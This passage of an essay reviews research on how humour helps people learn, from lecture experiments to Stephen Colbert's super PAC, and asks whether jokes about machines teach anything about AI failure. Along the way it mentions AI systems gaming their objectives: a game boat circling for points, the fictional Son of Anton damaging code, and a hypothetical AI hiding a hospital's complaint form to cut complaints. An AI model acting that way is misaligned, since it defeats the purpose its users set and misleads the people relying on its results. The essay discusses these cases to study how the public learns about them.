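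### Whether the joke carries the lesson

Researchers who study humour in teaching distinguish jokes that illustrate the concept being taught from unrelated jokes told to get students' attention. Persuasion studies often mix the two.

Kaplan and Pascoe (1977), in *Humorous Lectures and Humorous Examples*, showed 508 university students either a serious lecture or one of three funny versions. The jokes illustrated the concepts in one version, were unrelated to them in another, and were a mix of both kinds in the third. The students took a test straight afterwards and again six weeks later. The jokes made no difference to understanding on the first test, but six weeks later, students who had heard jokes that illustrated the concepts remembered those concepts better.

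The students had all understood the lecture about equally well, and the jokes helped them remember part of it. This delayed effect differs from the sleeper effect, in which people become more convinced over time of something they had first dismissed.

Ziv (1988), in *Teaching and Learning with Humor*, followed students through a semester of statistics. Students whose teacher used relevant jokes did better in the exam than students who took the same course without the jokes, and Ziv got a similar result in a psychology course. A semester is a better test than one lecture because any novelty has time to wear off. But a teacher who tells good jokes may also teach with more energy.

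However, jokes can make people remember the plain material around them less well. In *Effects of Humor on Sentence Memory*, Schmidt (1994) gave people lists that mixed funny sentences with plain ones. They remembered the funny sentences better, but part of that advantage came from poorer memory for the plain ones. When a list contained only one kind of sentence, the advantage disappeared. An article that describes an AI's comic blunder and then soberly explains how often such blunders occur also mixes funny and plain material, so its readers may remember only the blunder.

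Irrelevant details can make an explanation harder to learn even if they aren't funny. In *How Seductive Details Do Their Damage*, Harp and Mayer (1998) had students read about how lightning forms. Students whose version included striking but irrelevant facts about lightning recalled fewer of the main points and were worse at using the explanation to solve new problems.

In the story of Claudius, the metal cubes help to explain why the shop lost money, but the blue blazer, which is funnier, doesn't.

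### Stephen Colbert starts a super PAC

The best evidence that people can learn from comedy comes from American television. Stephen Colbert played a pompous conservative commentator on *The Colbert Report*, a satirical news programme. In 2011 he set up a real super PAC, an organisation that can raise and spend unlimited money on American elections as long as it doesn't coordinate its spending with a candidate. His lawyer, Trevor Potter, a former chairman of the Federal Election Commission, explained the rules on air.

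In January 2012 Colbert announced that he might stand for president, so he could no longer run the super PAC. He signed it over on camera to his friend and fellow comedian Jon Stewart. The two then assured the audience that they would not coordinate, while making it obvious that nothing stopped them from knowing each other's plans.

Colbert was a loophole-seeker in the sense used earlier, and he made each move in public so that viewers could see where the wording of the law departed from its purpose. To find the handover funny, they had to understand the rule against coordination at least roughly, because otherwise they would only have seen him sign a document.

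For *Stephen Colbert's Civics Lesson*, Hardy, Gottfried and colleagues (2014) surveyed more than 1,200 American adults by telephone after the 2012 election to find out whether viewers of Colbert's programme had learned about campaign finance. People who watched it knew more about the subject and felt better informed. Watching the programme was more strongly linked to knowledge than using other news sources, including newspapers and the cable news channels.

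A survey can't show that the programme caused the difference. People who already understand election law may enjoy jokes about it more, and although the researchers adjusted for other differences between viewers and non-viewers, they can't have measured them all. The survey also tested knowledge, which is where humour tends to have the most effect, and viewers could know a lot about super PACs without wanting to change the law.

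Colbert also had advantages that few comedies share. He kept returning to the subject for months, and an expert corrected him whenever he pretended to misunderstand. The super PAC was also real, with its own bank account, so viewers could not easily dismiss it as only a joke.

### Viewers who see a different joke

A study of the same programme found that audiences can disagree about what a deadpan comedian means. In *The Irony of Satire*, LaMarre, Landreville and Beam (2009) showed 332 people a clip of Colbert and asked what they thought of him. Conservatives and liberals found him about equally funny, but conservatives were more likely to say that he was only pretending to joke and meant what he said, while liberals were more likely to think he was a satirist who didn't mean it. The more conservative viewers were, the more they tended to think that Colbert disliked liberalism.

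People on both sides laughed, so an observer would have learned almost nothing from the laughter. The same is true of the laughter at the White House briefing.

Other people don't see a joke at all. *A qualitative study exploring Malaysian women’s preferences for authority or emotional appeals* asked women about messages encouraging breast cancer screening. In one humorous message, a doctor understood "breast language". Some women objected that breasts can't speak and that doctors rely on machines to examine them. Another message compared screening with choosing clothes, and one woman saw no connection. Several women felt that the humour made light of a serious illness.

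In that exchange, the audience took the joke literally. Interviews can't show how common this reaction is, but these show that a joke can fail before discounting begins. A viewer has to recognise the absurd reading as absurd to learn from it.

### Jokes in which the machine is the lesson

Research on teaching suggests that jokes about literal machines should be especially good at helping people learn. To understand the punchline about Son of Anton, a viewer has to work out how the machine went wrong, which is what the joke teaches. By Kaplan and Pascoe's standard, this joke illustrates its concept, so people should remember the concept for longer. Lazy Jack also lets listeners practise the inference with each new load.

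Discounting may do more damage to these jokes than to others, though, because their lesson is in the punchline. Miczo and Zhao analyse a 2016 line by the television host Conan O'Brien, who reported that Donald Trump had fallen to second place in a national poll, then joked that he was still first among Germans of the 1930s. A viewer could dismiss the second part as only a joke and still have learned about the poll. If the same viewer dismisses the punchline about Son of Anton, he learns only that a start-up used an AI to fix its code.

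Real incidents are harder to dismiss than invented ones. Readers can't dismiss the boat that went round in circles as a scriptwriter's invention, just as Colbert's viewers couldn't dismiss his super PAC as one. But readers can still doubt that the same thing would happen with more at stake, because the boat was only in a game or because Claudius only had a refrigerator to look after.

The finding that humour increases knowledge more than it changes attitudes should also apply to comedies about AI. A comedy may help viewers explain specification gaming without making them more inclined to check what an AI agent has done with their files.

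It is less clear that the results on trivialization apply. They conflict, and they concern dangers such as pregnancy that most viewers already understood and had views on. A viewer who has never thought about misaligned machines has no sense of danger for a joke to reduce, and the comedy may give him his first, though perhaps a small one. Much of the research also concerns political satire, which *From Punchlines to Punches* (2023) divides into light-hearted and acerbic kinds. Most jokes about literal machines are light-hearted and attack nobody in particular, so results from a comedian's attack on a politician may be a poor guide.

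Viewers' politics may also matter less, as long as opinions about AI don't follow party lines. But people can hold strong views about AI without belonging to a party. Futurism's writer and the founder of Andon Labs drew opposite conclusions from Project Vend, and both could laugh at the tungsten cubes without changing their minds.

The climate experiments give no good reason to prefer frightening stories about AI to funny ones, or the reverse. The main differences disappeared when the researchers looked again, and public knowledge of AI has been changing at least as fast as public knowledge of the climate.

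None of these experiments showed participants a comic machine. Researchers have tested fiction about robots, but for a different purpose. *Science Fiction Reduces the Eeriness of Android Robots* (Mara and Appel, 2015) describes a field experiment with 75 people, in which those who read a short story before meeting a humanlike robot found the robot less eerie. The story wasn't a comedy, and finding a robot less eerie doesn't mean understanding how it might fail.

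A suitable experiment would be easy to design. Researchers could show one group the Son of Anton scene, a second group the same events as a drama, and a third group a plain explanation. A week later, the researchers could describe an unfamiliar system, such as an AI that must reduce the number of complaints a hospital receives, and ask what might go wrong. People who had learned the principle would think of the AI hiding the complaint form. The researchers could then ask how serious that would be and whether it could really happen.

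They would also have to test whether people had learned the right principle. In most teaching studies, the joke illustrates something true, so remembering it helps. A viewer who expects every machine to understand as little as Hymie would be prepared for the circling boat but not for o3.
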